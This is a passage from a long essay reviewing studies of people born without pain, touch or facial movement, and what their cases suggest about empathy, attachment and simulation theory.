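The patients' success with the descriptions is the least surprising result, because anyone who grows up among people who feel pain hears that dentists' drills hurt and mosquito bites merely itch, and can repeat this without imagining either. The patients could also learn a good deal about how a person felt from the face. In the videos, they had to work out the pain from the event, and their own experience was a poor guide. Someone who has broken an ankle and walked home on it may think that a strained ankle is not very serious.

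Danziger and colleagues suggest that the patients gave low ratings because they lack the bodily resonance with others' pain that past pain shapes in most people. Simulation theorists would expect this, and the patients' weaker distress is consistent with it. But the patients may instead have been misinformed about how much a fall hurts, a mistake that Steven Byrnes's model of compassion also allows for. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Telling patients how much each accident had hurt and then measuring their distress again could help separate them.

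Patients who scored higher on the empathy questionnaire gave higher ratings of pain, both for faces and for accidents. The comparison group showed no such relationship. The researchers infer that people who have felt pain can recognise it in others without being especially empathic, whereas people who have not felt it need to make more of an effort to imagine it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 12 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.58 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one or two unusual patients can produce a correlation that size. People who describe themselves as very empathic might also give high pain ratings to be consistent, though the comparison group should then have shown the same pattern. Or the comparison group may simply have rated the accidents similarly, leaving little variation for empathy scores to explain.

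### Pictures of pain in the scanner

Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed this with *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), a brain-imaging study of 13 patients and 13 healthy people. The condition is so rare that some of the patients may have been in both studies. Participants looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations in one experiment and faces in pain in the other. In both, the researchers asked them to imagine how the person in the picture felt.

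According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the team expected the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex to respond less in the patients, because these regions supposedly resonate automatically with other people's pain. The team also thought the patients might rely more on midline brain regions, including the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, which help people imagine someone else's feelings.

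Although the insula and the cingulate cortex responded in both groups, only the healthy participants showed more physical arousal when these regions were more active (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009) adds that the patients had weaker activity in visual areas, which the researchers took to mean that the pictures stirred them less. That interpretation fits the patients' muted reaction to the accident videos.

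Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in two midline brain regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they looked at injured body parts and a posterior part of the cingulate cortex when they looked at faces. The comparison group showed neither relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that the patients made up for their lack of pain by taking the other person's perspective.

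The conclusion fits the 2006 findings, but it again depends on correlations in about a dozen people. The more empathic patients may simply have tried harder to follow the instruction to imagine the person's feelings. The activity also does not show that these regions made anyone's judgement more accurate.

### Does an active insula mean shared pain?

The patients' insula was active, even though a strict reading of the shared-representation account implies that their brains should have had no pain response of their own to reuse. Danziger and colleagues suggest that the insula registers how emotionally unpleasant a scene is. As Jarrett points out, the insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences.

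Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, later scanned two people with SCN9A mutations and four others of similar age while pressing a thin probe, 0.2 millimetres across, into the back of the hand 24 times. Both groups rated the sensation about equally strong, averaging 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The comparison participants all called it painful, but the two patients felt no pain. Even so, both patients had normal activity in the set of regions often called the "pain matrix", which includes the insula and the cingulate cortex. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference in the amount of activity, but it does show that these regions can respond to a jab that does not hurt.

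People can also be in pain without these regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain but still cried out, pulled away and suffered, at times excessively. This case is hard to reconcile with *Pain suffering and the self*, which treats the anterior insula as the source of distress. That paper also cites people born without pain as evidence that distress can occur without any signal of injury, but they reacted so mildly to the accident videos that it is unclear how much distress they felt.

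Experiments support the proposal that these regions respond to salience, meaning how much something stands out. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* cites experiments by Mouraux and colleagues in which painful and painless stimuli activated much the same areas, largely in proportion to how noticeable people found them. Other areas may still respond more specifically to pain, as *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* argues for an area near the insula. But a 2026 review, *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, reports growing doubt that activity in the "pain matrix" directly represents the experience of pain, since that activity also depends on novelty, expectation and attention.

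Defenders of shared representations can reasonably answer that the patients' insula may have become active by a different route. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, which suggests that the patients reason their way to the response, adds that a brain that develops without pain may organise these regions differently. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, suggest that the patients have learned by association which events count as painful, or that they use more general systems that also contribute to pain.

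Some evidence suggests that knowledge alone can produce the response. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked ordinary volunteers to empathise with patients who felt nothing during surgical procedures but were hurt by a soft touch. The volunteers' insula and cingulate cortex responded to the pain of the soft touch much as they did to the pain of people who reacted normally. A soft touch had presumably never hurt the volunteers, so they must have used what they had been told about the patients. Danziger and colleagues had asked their participants to imagine the other person's feelings, which would encourage this kind of thinking.

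If reasoning or mere salience can activate the insula, then its activity in an ordinary observer is weak evidence that the observer is sharing someone else's pain. Defenders of the view that observers share pain need to show that changing a person's own pain also changes their response to other people's. Several teams have tried to do this by dulling pain for a short time.

### Dulling pain for an hour

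In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017), Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier tested 20 healthy people and later excluded three because of movement or poor data. An anaesthetist used hypnosis to make each participant's right hand less sensitive. Under hypnosis, heat had to be 1.3 degrees higher on average before participants called it painful. They then looked at photographs of hands in a surgical setting, some in pain and some in unpleasant but painless situations, and pressed a button whenever they saw a left hand.

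Without hypnosis, the painful photographs produced more activity than the painless ones in several regions, including the anterior insula and the amygdala. Under hypnosis, these differences were no longer significant. Salience does not easily explain this, because rare pictures of other body parts still produced strong activity in the insula under hypnosis, even more than without it. The participants also pressed the button just as quickly and accurately, so they were probably still paying attention.

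The result is good evidence that people's response to others' pain can change along with their own pain, but weaker evidence that it depends on it. People who have just been persuaded that a hand is numb may become calmer about hands in general. Braboszcz and colleagues found that the amygdala became more closely linked to a prefrontal area involved in inhibition, which could mean that participants were dampening their emotions.

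Placebos avoid the need for hypnosis, though they also work through people's expectations. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work by Rütgen and colleagues, who gave participants an inactive pill and told them it was a painkiller. The participants' own pain decreased. When a signal indicated that another person was receiving a painful shock, they also reported less empathy and less unpleasantness than people who had taken no pill, and their mid-cingulate cortex and left insula were less active. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, removed both effects. Another research group found similar changes in ratings with real painkillers.

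Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know whether observers share the sensation itself or only how unpleasant it is. They told participants that a gel on the right hand was a strong anaesthetic and that the gel on the left was inactive, though neither contained a drug. To make the story convincing, the researchers secretly gave the right hand weaker shocks. They excluded 20 of the 78 recruits because the trick did not work on them, and 13 more for other reasons, which left 45.

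These participants saw photographs of everyday accidents to people's left and right hands. If we understand an injury to someone's right hand by using our brain's map of our own right hand, a numb right hand should reduce empathy specifically for pain in right hands. The researchers registered this prediction in advance, but neither participants' ratings nor their brain activity supported it. The anterior insula was more active when they saw right hands in pain, the opposite of what the prediction implied.

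Unplanned analyses suggested that the placebo affected empathy generally, regardless of the hand. But everyone had received the placebo gel, so this finding needs to be confirmed with an untreated group. Together with Rütgen's results, it suggests that observers may share something of how bad an injury feels but not where it hurts. That is a much weaker form of simulation than many people mean by feeling another person's pain.

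The insula was less active after a temporary placebo but responded normally in patients who had never felt pain. One explanation for these seemingly opposite results is that people who grow up with pain come to rely on their own experience of it to judge pain in others, while people who grow up without it learn to judge by other means. Sessa and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about how people with Möbius syndrome recognize expressions.

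Hypnosis and placebos also act on a different part of the nervous system from congenital insensitivity to pain. They change how the brain processes signals from the nerves, and may make many kinds of unpleasant feelings milder. Hartmann and colleagues mention that placebo painkillers also reduced people's discomfort at an unpleasant touch, both when they felt it themselves and when someone else did. In most people with congenital insensitivity to pain, the fault is in the nerves outside the brain, and the capacity for other unpleasant feelings is probably intact. If empathy draws on unpleasant feelings in general, a placebo should reduce empathy much more than a lack of nociceptors does. On this view, the experimental results are consistent, and pain is only one of several experiences from which people can learn what suffering is like.

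### A woman with little pain and little fear

A retired Scottish woman is a harder test of this idea, because she seems to feel little pain or anxiety. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, report that she had a hand operation at a hospital in Inverness when she was 66. The operation is normally very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards. After an earlier hip replacement, she had rated her pain at zero out of ten every time except once, when she rated it one. She had taken no painkillers for a broken wrist, and had often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning. When she ate Scotch bonnet chillies, she felt a pleasant glow.

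Her nociceptors appear to be intact, but her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison participants. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and an enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down. She has a common genetic variant that makes the enzyme less active, and is also missing a stretch of DNA close to its gene, in a region that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, later removed the same stretch from human cells in the laboratory, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. The missing DNA includes a sequence that normally increases the gene's activity. Without it, chemical tags also build up on the gene and help to reduce its activity.

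The woman scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. If people without pain understand injuries by drawing on fear and sadness, she has less to draw on than Danziger's patients did. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. They do not report a test of empathy, so nobody knows whether she would have underestimated the pain of the accidents in the videos.

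NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* quotes an interview with her by Ariel Levy in the New Yorker, which gives her surname as Cameron. She recalls that she did not realise she was different until she was 65. She could tell when people were upset or hurt, and did not think them silly for crying. She assumed that "I haven't hurt myself as much as they have".

Cameron knew that a fall had not hurt her, so when a similar fall made someone else cry, she mistakenly concluded that their injury must be worse. This was generous, since she could have concluded that they were making a fuss. But this reasoning depends on seeing the other person's reaction. If someone fell and kept quiet, she might well assume that they were fine, as the patients in the 2006 study often seem to have done. An interview about a long life is only weak evidence of how she thought as a child, and she may remember herself as kinder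 than she was, but it does describe how someone with almost no pain made sense of other people's.

### Helping, and learning not to hurt

Participants in Danziger's two studies rated pain, answered questions about their emotions and looked at pictures, but had no opportunity to help anyone. The patients' normal scores on the empathy scale are encouraging, but the scale mainly measures emotional sharing, so the scores are weak evidence of concern. Accurate ratings of pain are even weaker evidence, since people with psychopathic traits may recognise suffering and not care about it.

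The studies did not test moral values either, so they don't show whether people who have never felt pain think hitting someone is as wrong as others do, and for the same reasons. They might say that hitting is cruel, or talk more about humiliation, injury and breaking rules. They might also judge a careless driver more leniently if they underestimate the victim's suffering.

Childhood is a larger gap in the evidence, because Danziger and colleagues tested adolescents and adults, who had already had many years to learn what hurts other people. A small boy who feels no pain and bites his sister cannot work out from being bitten himself why she minds. But he can hear her scream and see her face, and his parents can explain what he has done. The 2006 results suggest that he might learn fairly easily not to do things that make people cry immediately. He might take longer to see the harm in a push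 near the top of the stairs, before anyone has fallen.

An experiment could distinguish a lack of concern for others' pain from a lack of information about it. Patients would receive some money and could spend part of it to spare a stranger a painful shock. In one condition they would see the stranger's face during an earlier shock, and in another only the electrode on the stranger's arm. If they paid as much as other people when they saw the face but less when they saw only the electrode, the problem would be in judging pain. If they paid less even when the stranger's face clearly showed severe pain, personal experience of pain would seem much more important to concern than existing studies suggest.

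## Born without touch

A child who feels no pain can usually still feel touch. Some researchers have doubted that a baby lacking both senses could survive. Medical Xpress (2024) quoted the neuroscientist David Ginty as saying "there's no way to survive without touch". McGlone, Uvnäs Moberg and colleagues (2024), in *Touch medicine*, wrote that nobody had reported a newborn with a complete loss of touch, and that such a baby would not be viable.

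Kim, an American woman in her forties, has never felt anything on her skin. She has a law degree and works in legal research. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes her history, senses and relationships. If children need touch to become attached to anyone, Kim should have had serious difficulties with other people all her life.

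### Why touch seemed indispensable

*Physical contact in parent-infant relationship* (Yoshida and Funato, 2021) describes how Harlow's infant monkeys clung to their cloth figure when frightened and used it as a safe base for exploring. Toddlers use their parents in much the same way. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory, came to see physical contact as an essential basis for a child's bond with a caregiver.

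Studies of children in institutions provided similar evidence. McGlone and colleagues describe René Spitz's mid-twentieth-century observations of infants living in nursing homes after separation from their mothers. The infants had enough food and good hygiene, but the staff rarely held them. Many died, and others became depressed or developed serious behavioural problems. Researchers later saw similar effects in Romanian orphans. But neglect had deprived these children of a caregiver as well as of touch, so the lack of touch may not have caused all of the harm.

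Researchers have also raised infant monkeys that could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. The infants made the same movements over and over, explored and played little, and grew up to be poor mothers. This is better evidence that touch matters, although the infants also had no adult to look after them or respond to them.

An experiment on rats comes closer to isolating touch. Rat pups separated from their mothers grow slowly and react strongly to stress. Stroking them with a brush, to imitate a mother's licking, almost completely reversed these effects, but moving them about did not help. However, newborn rats can neither see nor hear, so apart from touch they have far fewer ways than a human baby to tell that a mother is there.

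The slow nerve fibres that respond to stroking gave researchers another reason to think touch is special. Signals in these fibres, called C-tactile afferents, travel at about a metre per second. Yngve Zotterman discovered them in cats in 1939, and other Swedish researchers found them in humans in the late 1980s. In an experiment described in *A Pathway for Pleasant Touch* (Löken, 2009), researchers recorded from single nerve fibres while a soft brush moved across the skin at six speeds, from 0.1 to 30 centimetres per second. C-tactile fibres responded most at speeds of 1 to 10 centimetres per second, which people also found most pleasant. The thicker, faster fibres that carry detailed information about touch did not show this pattern.

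C-tactile fibres send signals to the posterior insula, which soft stroking already activates in babies a few weeks old. But the pleasure of a caress does not depend on these fibres alone. *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans* reports on patients whose surgeons had cut the part of the spinal cord thought to carry the fibres' signals, to relieve severe pain. The patients found stroking as pleasant as before. Case, Madian and colleagues (2023), in *Aβ-CT Affective Touch*, conclude that the thicker fibres also contribute to the pleasure. Someone who lacks only C-tactile fibres may therefore still enjoy being touched, but Kim appears to lack both kinds.

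### What Kim cannot feel, and what she can

Kim has a rare inherited condition, hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type II. She was born eight weeks early and did not cry when hospital staff pricked her heel or took blood. A doctor who examined her at seven months described "the most complete sensory loss imaginable". When she was 31 months old, surgeons at the Mayo Clinic removed a piece of nerve from her leg, and she did not react when they cut her skin or the nerve. The sample contained none of the thick, insulated fibres that carry most information about touch.

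At 26, she could not feel warmth, cold or vibration. Mason and colleagues examined her again when she was 38. With her eyes closed, she did not notice a fine filament, a sharp point or a cold probe anywhere on her face or body, and she could not tell where her hands and feet were. In a school cookery class, she had once held a pizza pan straight from the oven and did not realise it had burned her until she saw the blisters hours later.

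The absence of C-tactile fibres is harder to establish, because they are thin and ordinary nerve tests mainly detect thick fibres. But Kim feels neither pain nor temperature, which other thin fibres carry. When she was a baby, doctors injected histamine into her skin, and it produced a bump without the usual spreading redness, which depends on thin fibres. *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021) also reports that a neurological examination found no working thin fibres in the skin of her body or head.

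Mason and colleagues do not describe a test of deep pressure, such as the squeeze of a hug. In *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional PIEZO2 channels*, Case, Liljencrantz and colleagues (2021) tested two people who had lost their thick touch fibres as adults. Neither could feel a cuff tightening around the leg until the pressure was close to painful. Kim lacks these fibres and also cannot feel pain, so she probably feels nothing when someone squeezes her.

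Kim has some feeling inside her mouth. She could tell whether something was touching the top or bottom of it, but not the left or right side, and she gagged when the researchers touched the back of her throat. Her mouth can have given her little experience of the comforting contact that might support attachment, because she could not suck as a baby, was fed through a tube until she was about six months old and never sucked her thumb.

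Kim occasionally feels something inside her body, and finds it unpleasant and worrying. Her sense of smell is weak, but she named 12 of 16 smells correctly on one test. She has almost no sense of taste. She identified only one of 16 flavoured strips, although a strip sometimes made her grimace. At 35, she said she did not know what "sweet" and "salty" meant. Her sight, hearing and balance are normal.

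Kim therefore grew up without pain, with little or no experience of sweetness, and without feeling her parents' touch. These are three of the most familiar innate rewards. People who lack only pain might learn concern through touch instead, but she could not have.

### Her development and personality

At seven months, Kim was "socially responsive", according to her medical records. She spoke in complete sentences by 31 months and was reading by age three. At primary school, she felt "socially behind", and remembers that other children did not want to associate with her. She found a more mature group of friends at high school and is still in contact with some of them. She told the researchers about love, intimacy, anger and reconciliation in her relationships, smiling or crying as she spoke.

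At 44, Kim visited the University of Chicago twice, six months apart, for two days of psychological assessment each time. Mason and colleagues give most of the results as ranges and do not report the scores.

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Above average |
| Word knowledge | Exceptionally high |
| Naming objects | Exceptionally low; she missed three words to do with food and cooking, but recalled them with hints |
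| Learning and remembering words | Average to high average |
| Attention, working memory and problem-solving | Above average |
| Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule | Did not support a diagnosis of autism |
| Personality questionnaire | Clinical anxiety, raised aggression and a strong need for approval, but no sign of a psychiatric disorder |
| Stigma questionnaire | Frequent experience of disrespect |

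The researchers chose assistants who varied in age, sex and personality to see how Kim got on with different people. She made appropriate eye contact, quickly built rapport with them and asked about their thoughts and feelings. Her mother and sister did not remember Kim having any early problems with social behaviour or controlling her emotions.

These observations make a severe social impairment very unlikely, but they are less informative about concern for others. Mason and colleagues write that Kim recognises other people's emotions, but they report no standard test of this and no test of empathy, theory of mind or moral reasoning. Keeping friends for more than twenty years is good evidence that she can form lasting bonds, and some evidence that she cares about people. We cannot tell from this how her concern compares with other people's, or what she thinks is right and wrong.

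Kim's anxiety is the most obvious reason to doubt that her development was normal. As a teenager, she had bouts of vomiting when anxious, which stopped with medication. The paper describes her anxiety as mild in one place and moderate to severe in another. The higher rating covers only anxious thoughts and feelings, while the lower one may also include physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart, of which she had few. An attachment theorist might see her anxiety and need for approval as signs of an insecure childhood.

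But Kim has good reasons to worry. She fears dying of a burst appendix, for instance, because she might not feel it. Strangers often assume she has an intellectual disability. When she was in gifted classes at middle school, a doctor asked her mother whether Kim could read. Treatment like this could make anyone anxious for respect and quick to anger. Mason and colleagues therefore interpret her anxiety as a sensible response to her situation, which is plausible but hard to test in one person. Her need for approval is also compatible with Steven Byrnes's model, in which seeing a face or hearing a voice can trigger an innate drive to be liked.

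### How her parents' care could have reached her

Mason and colleagues think that Kim experienced her parents' care through their gaze, their voices and the movement of being carried and rocked. She would have sensed this movement through her sense of balance, even though she could not feel the arms around her. They point out that babies develop normally in cultures that combine these forms of care differently. Mothers in some traditional societies carry their babies against their skin, facing outwards, for much of the day and night. In more individualistic societies, mothers more often hold their babies face to face, which allows more eye contact.

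Kim's parents could also feel her when they held her, which helps parents become attached to a baby. They loved her from the start and fought for her treatment when doctors were pessimistic. Other parents might be discouraged by a baby who does not suck, rarely cries when hurt and shows no pleasure in being stroked. Kim's case shows that a child without touch can cope well when her parents are devoted, but we don't know whether she would cope as well with tired or indifferent parents.

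The explanation seems to conflict with the animal experiments, in which movement did not help separated rat pups, and seeing and hearing other monkeys did not protect isolated infant monkeys. But the people Kim saw and heard were paying attention to her. When she looked at her mother, her mother could smile, speak or pick her up. The isolated monkeys had no responsive adult, and this may have contributed as much to their poor development as the lack of touch.

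Kim's development is also relevant to the allostasis account, on which babies come to value caregivers because caregivers relieve hunger and cold. Kim could not feel warmth on her skin or enjoy the taste of milk, and she was fed through a tube for her first six months. On a simple version of the account, this should have weakened the link between her parents and bodily relief. But the brain can also detect sugar and hormones in the blood without any signal from the skin, so feeding may still have been rewarding. Byrnes's model explains her attachment more easily, because her parents' faces and voices could have activated innate social drives by themselves.

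Some researchers think touch also teaches babies where their own bodies end and other people begin. A child who never learned this might struggle to tell another person's distress from their own. Miall and colleagues compared Kim with Ian, who lost touch and the sense of limb position below the neck when he was 19. Most people respond differently to something they see close to their hands than to something further away. Kim did too, as long as she could see her hands, but Ian did not. The researchers suggest that Kim's brain uses sight to keep track of her body without conscious effort. She was less accurate than Ian and the comparison participants at locating the parts of her hand when she couldn't see it, but UChicago Medicine's *Evidence shows how the human brain may tap into visual cues* describes her as having a secure sense of her own body.

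Mason and colleagues conclude that love is what matters for a child's development, and that it can be conveyed in many ways. This goes further than their evidence. Kim had loving parents and no touch, so her case can show that touch is unnecessary, but not that love was decisive. Showing that would require comparing her with children who lacked touch and grew up with much less affection, and nobody has reported any such children.

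Much of the evidence about her childhood also comes from her and her family's memories, and the researchers assessed her only in middle age. Her medical records make the account more credible, since doctors noted both her missing senses and her social responsiveness when she was a baby. The study came out as a preprint in August 2024, and no journal version or published critique seems to have appeared since. Replication would be difficult because no similar case is known.

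### People who lack part of touch

More people are born without the protein PIEZO2, which lets nerve cells respond to many kinds of pressure, stretch and vibration. NIH's *"Sixth sense" may be more than just a feeling* (2016) describes two unrelated patients with the condition, aged 9 and 19. They staggered when they tried to walk blindfolded because they could not tell where their limbs were. Both could feel a brush on hairy skin, but one described it as prickly. Their pain, itch and temperature sensations were normal.

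*Genetic and clinical spectrum of PIEZO2-related disorders* (Akinci, Ozyilmaz and colleagues, 2025) describes 21 people with two faulty copies of PIEZO2. Everyone tested had an impaired sense of vibration and joint position but could feel pain, temperature and a light prod on the forearm. In the 2021 experiments with pressure cuffs, people with this condition felt deep pressure almost as well as anyone else. They can therefore feel the warmth and squeeze of a hug, so they are a much weaker test than Kim of whether attachment requires touch.

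People born without working PIEZO2 may get little pleasure from a caress. Lam, von Buchholtz and colleagues (2023), in *PIEZO2 and perineal mechanosensation are essential for sexual function*, interviewed five adults with the condition, who felt no direct pleasure from gentle touch. All five were sexually active and described sex as satisfying, although they had weak orgasms or none. They had learned to compensate with other sensations, and closeness to a partner may also have been rewarding. Research on PIEZO2 has concentrated on sensation and movement, so it offers little direct evidence about attachment or concern for others.

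*Reduced C-afferent fibre density affects perceived pleasantness and empathy for touch* describes ten carriers of an NGF mutation from northern Sweden who found slow stroking less pleasant than people usually do. They also rated touch between other people, and their ratings of the strokes they saw closely resembled their ratings of the strokes they felt. The researchers conclude that people use their own experience of touch to judge how it feels to others.

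Simulation theorists would expect this result, which resembles the low ratings that people born without pain gave to accident videos. Participants may also have been consistent because they used the same kind of rating scale twice. A man who finds stroking dull might not think to stroke a crying friend's arm, but he could still comfort her by sitting with her and making her tea.

Some people born without pain may also miss part of the pleasure of touch. *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function* (Middleton, Perini and colleagues, 2022) reports that six people whose insensitivity to pain results from faults in the sodium channel Nav1.7 processed gentle stroking abnormally. If any of the patients in Danziger's studies had such faults, their ordinary empathy scores are more impressive, because they grew up with weakened senses of both pain and gentle touch.

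### What touch may still contribute

Mason and colleagues accept that touch normally influences how children develop. Some of the best evidence comes from babies who, like Kim, were born early. Premature babies who receive massage gain more weight, and Yoshida and Funato report that it makes no difference whether a mother or a trained professional gives it. Touch therefore seems to help even without a close relationship, though weight gain is not a measure of concern for others. In another study, premature babies spent time against a parent's bare skin over 14 days after birth. At age ten, they did better on measures of cognitive development than children who had not received this care. The contact may have helped them directly, or it may have changed how their parents treated them.

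Experiments on mice suggest that oversensitivity to touch does more harm to social development when it starts early. The Transmitter's *Autism-linked genes shape touch processing through different mechanisms at different times* describes four strains of mice that are oversensitive to touch. Two were oversensitive from early life and had social difficulties as adults. The other two became oversensitive only later and did not have these difficulties. But too much sensation may do more harm than none, because a pup that finds contact irritating has a reason to avoid its mother, and Kim had no such reason to avoid her parents' arms.

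In people, the evidence linking touch to concern for others is mostly correlational. Ellwood (2021), in *Physical touch during early life appears to play a key role*, reports on three studies in which people who received more affectionate touch as children showed more empathy and social engagement. Affectionate parents probably also listen and explain more, and they share genes with their children, which could also explain the link.

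The pleasure of a caress may be partly a result of good relationships as well as a cause of them. Spitoni, Zingaretti and colleagues (2020), in *Disorganized Attachment pattern affects the perception of Affective Touch*, interviewed 63 adults about their childhood relationships. Seventeen had a disorganised pattern of attachment, which is associated with loss or abuse. They were as good as the others at detecting touch but found gentle stroking less pleasant. The same interview would be a useful test for Kim, since its questions are about relationships and answering them does not require a sense of touch.

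Solano Durán and Isaac, in *Development of interoception* (2026), argue that a parent's gentle touch also helps babies learn to sense and interpret the state of their own bodies, which later helps them manage their emotions. Kim partly fits this proposal. She describes anxiety as racing thoughts, tight muscles and an urge to swallow, and anger as "a war in [her] head", but rarely mentions a pounding heart or sweaty hands. However, her missing nerve fibres explain this more simply than a lack of gentle touch does. She also identifies and describes her emotions easily, so she seems to have learned to recognise them with very little information from her skin or heartbeat.

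## Möbius syndrome: growing up without facial expression

A baby with Möbius syndrome can see her parents' faces and, unlike Kim, feel their arms, but she cannot smile back at them as Kim could.

Möbius syndrome is named after Paul Julius Möbius, a German physician who described it in 1888 (Facial Palsy UK, *Moebius syndrome*). In people with the syndrome, two pairs of nerves that run from the brainstem are missing or underdeveloped at birth. These are the sixth cranial nerves, which turn the eyes outwards, and the seventh, which move the muscles used to smile, frown, close the eyes and shape the lips for speech. The resulting facial paralysis usually affects both sides of the face, but sometimes only one. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* gives estimates ranging from one in 50,000 births to one in 500,000. Some people with the syndrome also have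 trouble moving the tongue and swallowing, which can make them difficult to feed as babies.

A child with a still face cannot copy other people's expressions and never feels themselves smile. According to simulation theory, both should make it harder to understand what a smile means. The child also cannot use a smile to get a parent's attention. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* (De Stefani, Ardizzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how parents usually respond to a baby's expressions by copying them and adding signals of their own, such as raised eyebrows. Mothers of babies with a cleft lip do this less, and their babies become less expressive. Parents of a baby with Möbius syndrome have even fewer expressions to copy.

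The child still sees other people's expressions, so researchers have mostly asked whether people with the syndrome understand them.

### Early tests of recognising emotions

Giannini and colleagues published the first test in 1984. They showed a woman with Möbius syndrome videos of people playing slot machines for one of three jackpots, and asked her to tell from the players' faces which jackpot each was playing for. The 300 comparison participants could do this, but she could not do it at all. She said she could not interpret expressions in everyday life either. *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* (Bate, Cook and colleagues, 2013) notes that she had above-average intelligence and no perceptual problems. Strong simulation theory predicts her failure, but a single case cannot show that paralysis caused it.

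Later participants did much better. In 2000, Calder and colleagues showed three people with the syndrome ten photographs of each of six emotions, and none was significantly impaired at recognizing them. The researchers then used a computer to blend expressions that people often confuse, such as surprise and fear. On this harder test, one person was impaired, one was borderline and one performed normally.

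Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto ran the largest study, which was online and compared 37 adults who had the syndrome with 37 who did not. Participants chose a label, such as anger, contempt or fear, for each of 42 faces. The two groups were about equally accurate, and people who said they could make more expressions did no better than those who said they could make fewer. This is good evidence against a large deficit, but a study of this size would miss a deficit of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time.

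Bate and colleagues tested six people much more thoroughly. The table shows their scores on three tests, with the average of a matched comparison group of eight people in brackets. An asterisk marks a total significantly below that average.

| Participant | Facial movement | Basic expressions (out of 60) | Blended expressions (out of 120) | Expressions from the eyes alone (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
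| MB1 | Slight puckering of the mouth | 43 (52) | 91* (110) | 16* (28) |
| MB2 | Slight, on one side of the mouth | 41 (46) | 83 (100) | 19 (24) |
| MB3 | None | 39* (52) | 97* (110) | 20* (28) |
| MB4 | Slight puckering of the mouth | 51 (52) | 110 (110) | 26 (28) |
| MB5 | Can smile, purse the lips and move the forehead | 45 (51) | 88* (110) | 24 (29) |
| MB6 | A small wrinkle beside the mouth | 45 (52) | 110 (110) | 25 (28) |

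Every participant except MB4 scored significantly low on at least one test or one emotion. In the basic test, MB3 recognised all ten disgusted faces but none of the ten angry ones, so she may have been labelling angry faces as disgusted.

Participants who could move their faces more did not consistently score higher. MB5 could move his face far more than the others, yet he recognised only two of the 20 angry faces in the blended test. MB4 could barely move hers and did about as well as the comparison group. She told the researchers that she had always been fascinated by faces, and they noticed that she studied theirs for an unusually long time.

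Many of the participants' difficulties did not involve emotion. Four of the six did badly at sorting faces by similarity to a target face, and several struggled with objects or simple shapes. Bate and colleagues suspect that people with impaired eye movements get less practice at looking at faces, especially in early childhood.

Participants also imagined expressions and answered questions about them, such as whether the lips curl up. Five of the six did this normally, and the sixth was equally poor at imagining objects. A person can therefore know what an expression looks like without ever having made it.

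### Children's bodies and other people's feelings

De Stefani and colleagues wanted to know whether children with the syndrome react physically to other people's emotions, which is closer to sharing an emotion than naming an expression is. They first checked whether eight children with the syndrome, aged nine on average, could recognise expressions. Each child watched ten short clips of a face that stayed neutral or changed from neutral to disgusted, surprised, angry or happy, and pressed a key when they recognised the expression. They were as fast as 18 children of the same age without the syndrome, and got 92% right compared with the other group's 97%, a difference of about half a mistake per child.

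The researchers then showed the same expressions to 13 other children with the syndrome and 16 without. A thermal camera measured the children's facial temperature, which depends partly on how the nervous system adjusts blood flow to the skin. Compared with neutral expressions, emotional ones warmed the faces of children without the syndrome by about 0.05 degrees and cooled the faces of those with it by about 0.08 degrees. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* had reported weaker temperature changes in nine younger children as they watched emotional cartoons.

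The team also measured how much each child's heart rate rose and fell with breathing. This variation, called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, reflects how strongly the vagus nerve slows the heart. It was lower at rest in the children with the syndrome, but it changed by similar amounts in both groups when they watched the faces.

De Stefani and colleagues conclude that children who cannot simulate an expression respond to it less strongly, but the evidence for this is weak. Six of the 13 children had paralysis on only one side, so they could still smile with the other. Moving muscles produce heat, so facial temperature may be a poor measure of emotion in a paralysed face. The resting heart measurements were taken while the children watched a screensaver, so they cannot show how the children respond to other people. Möbius syndrome can also affect the vagus nerve. None of the 13 children had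 a recorded vagus problem, but a mild one could reduce the variation in heart rate even if a lack of mimicry had no effect.

### Two successes and the reviewers' objections

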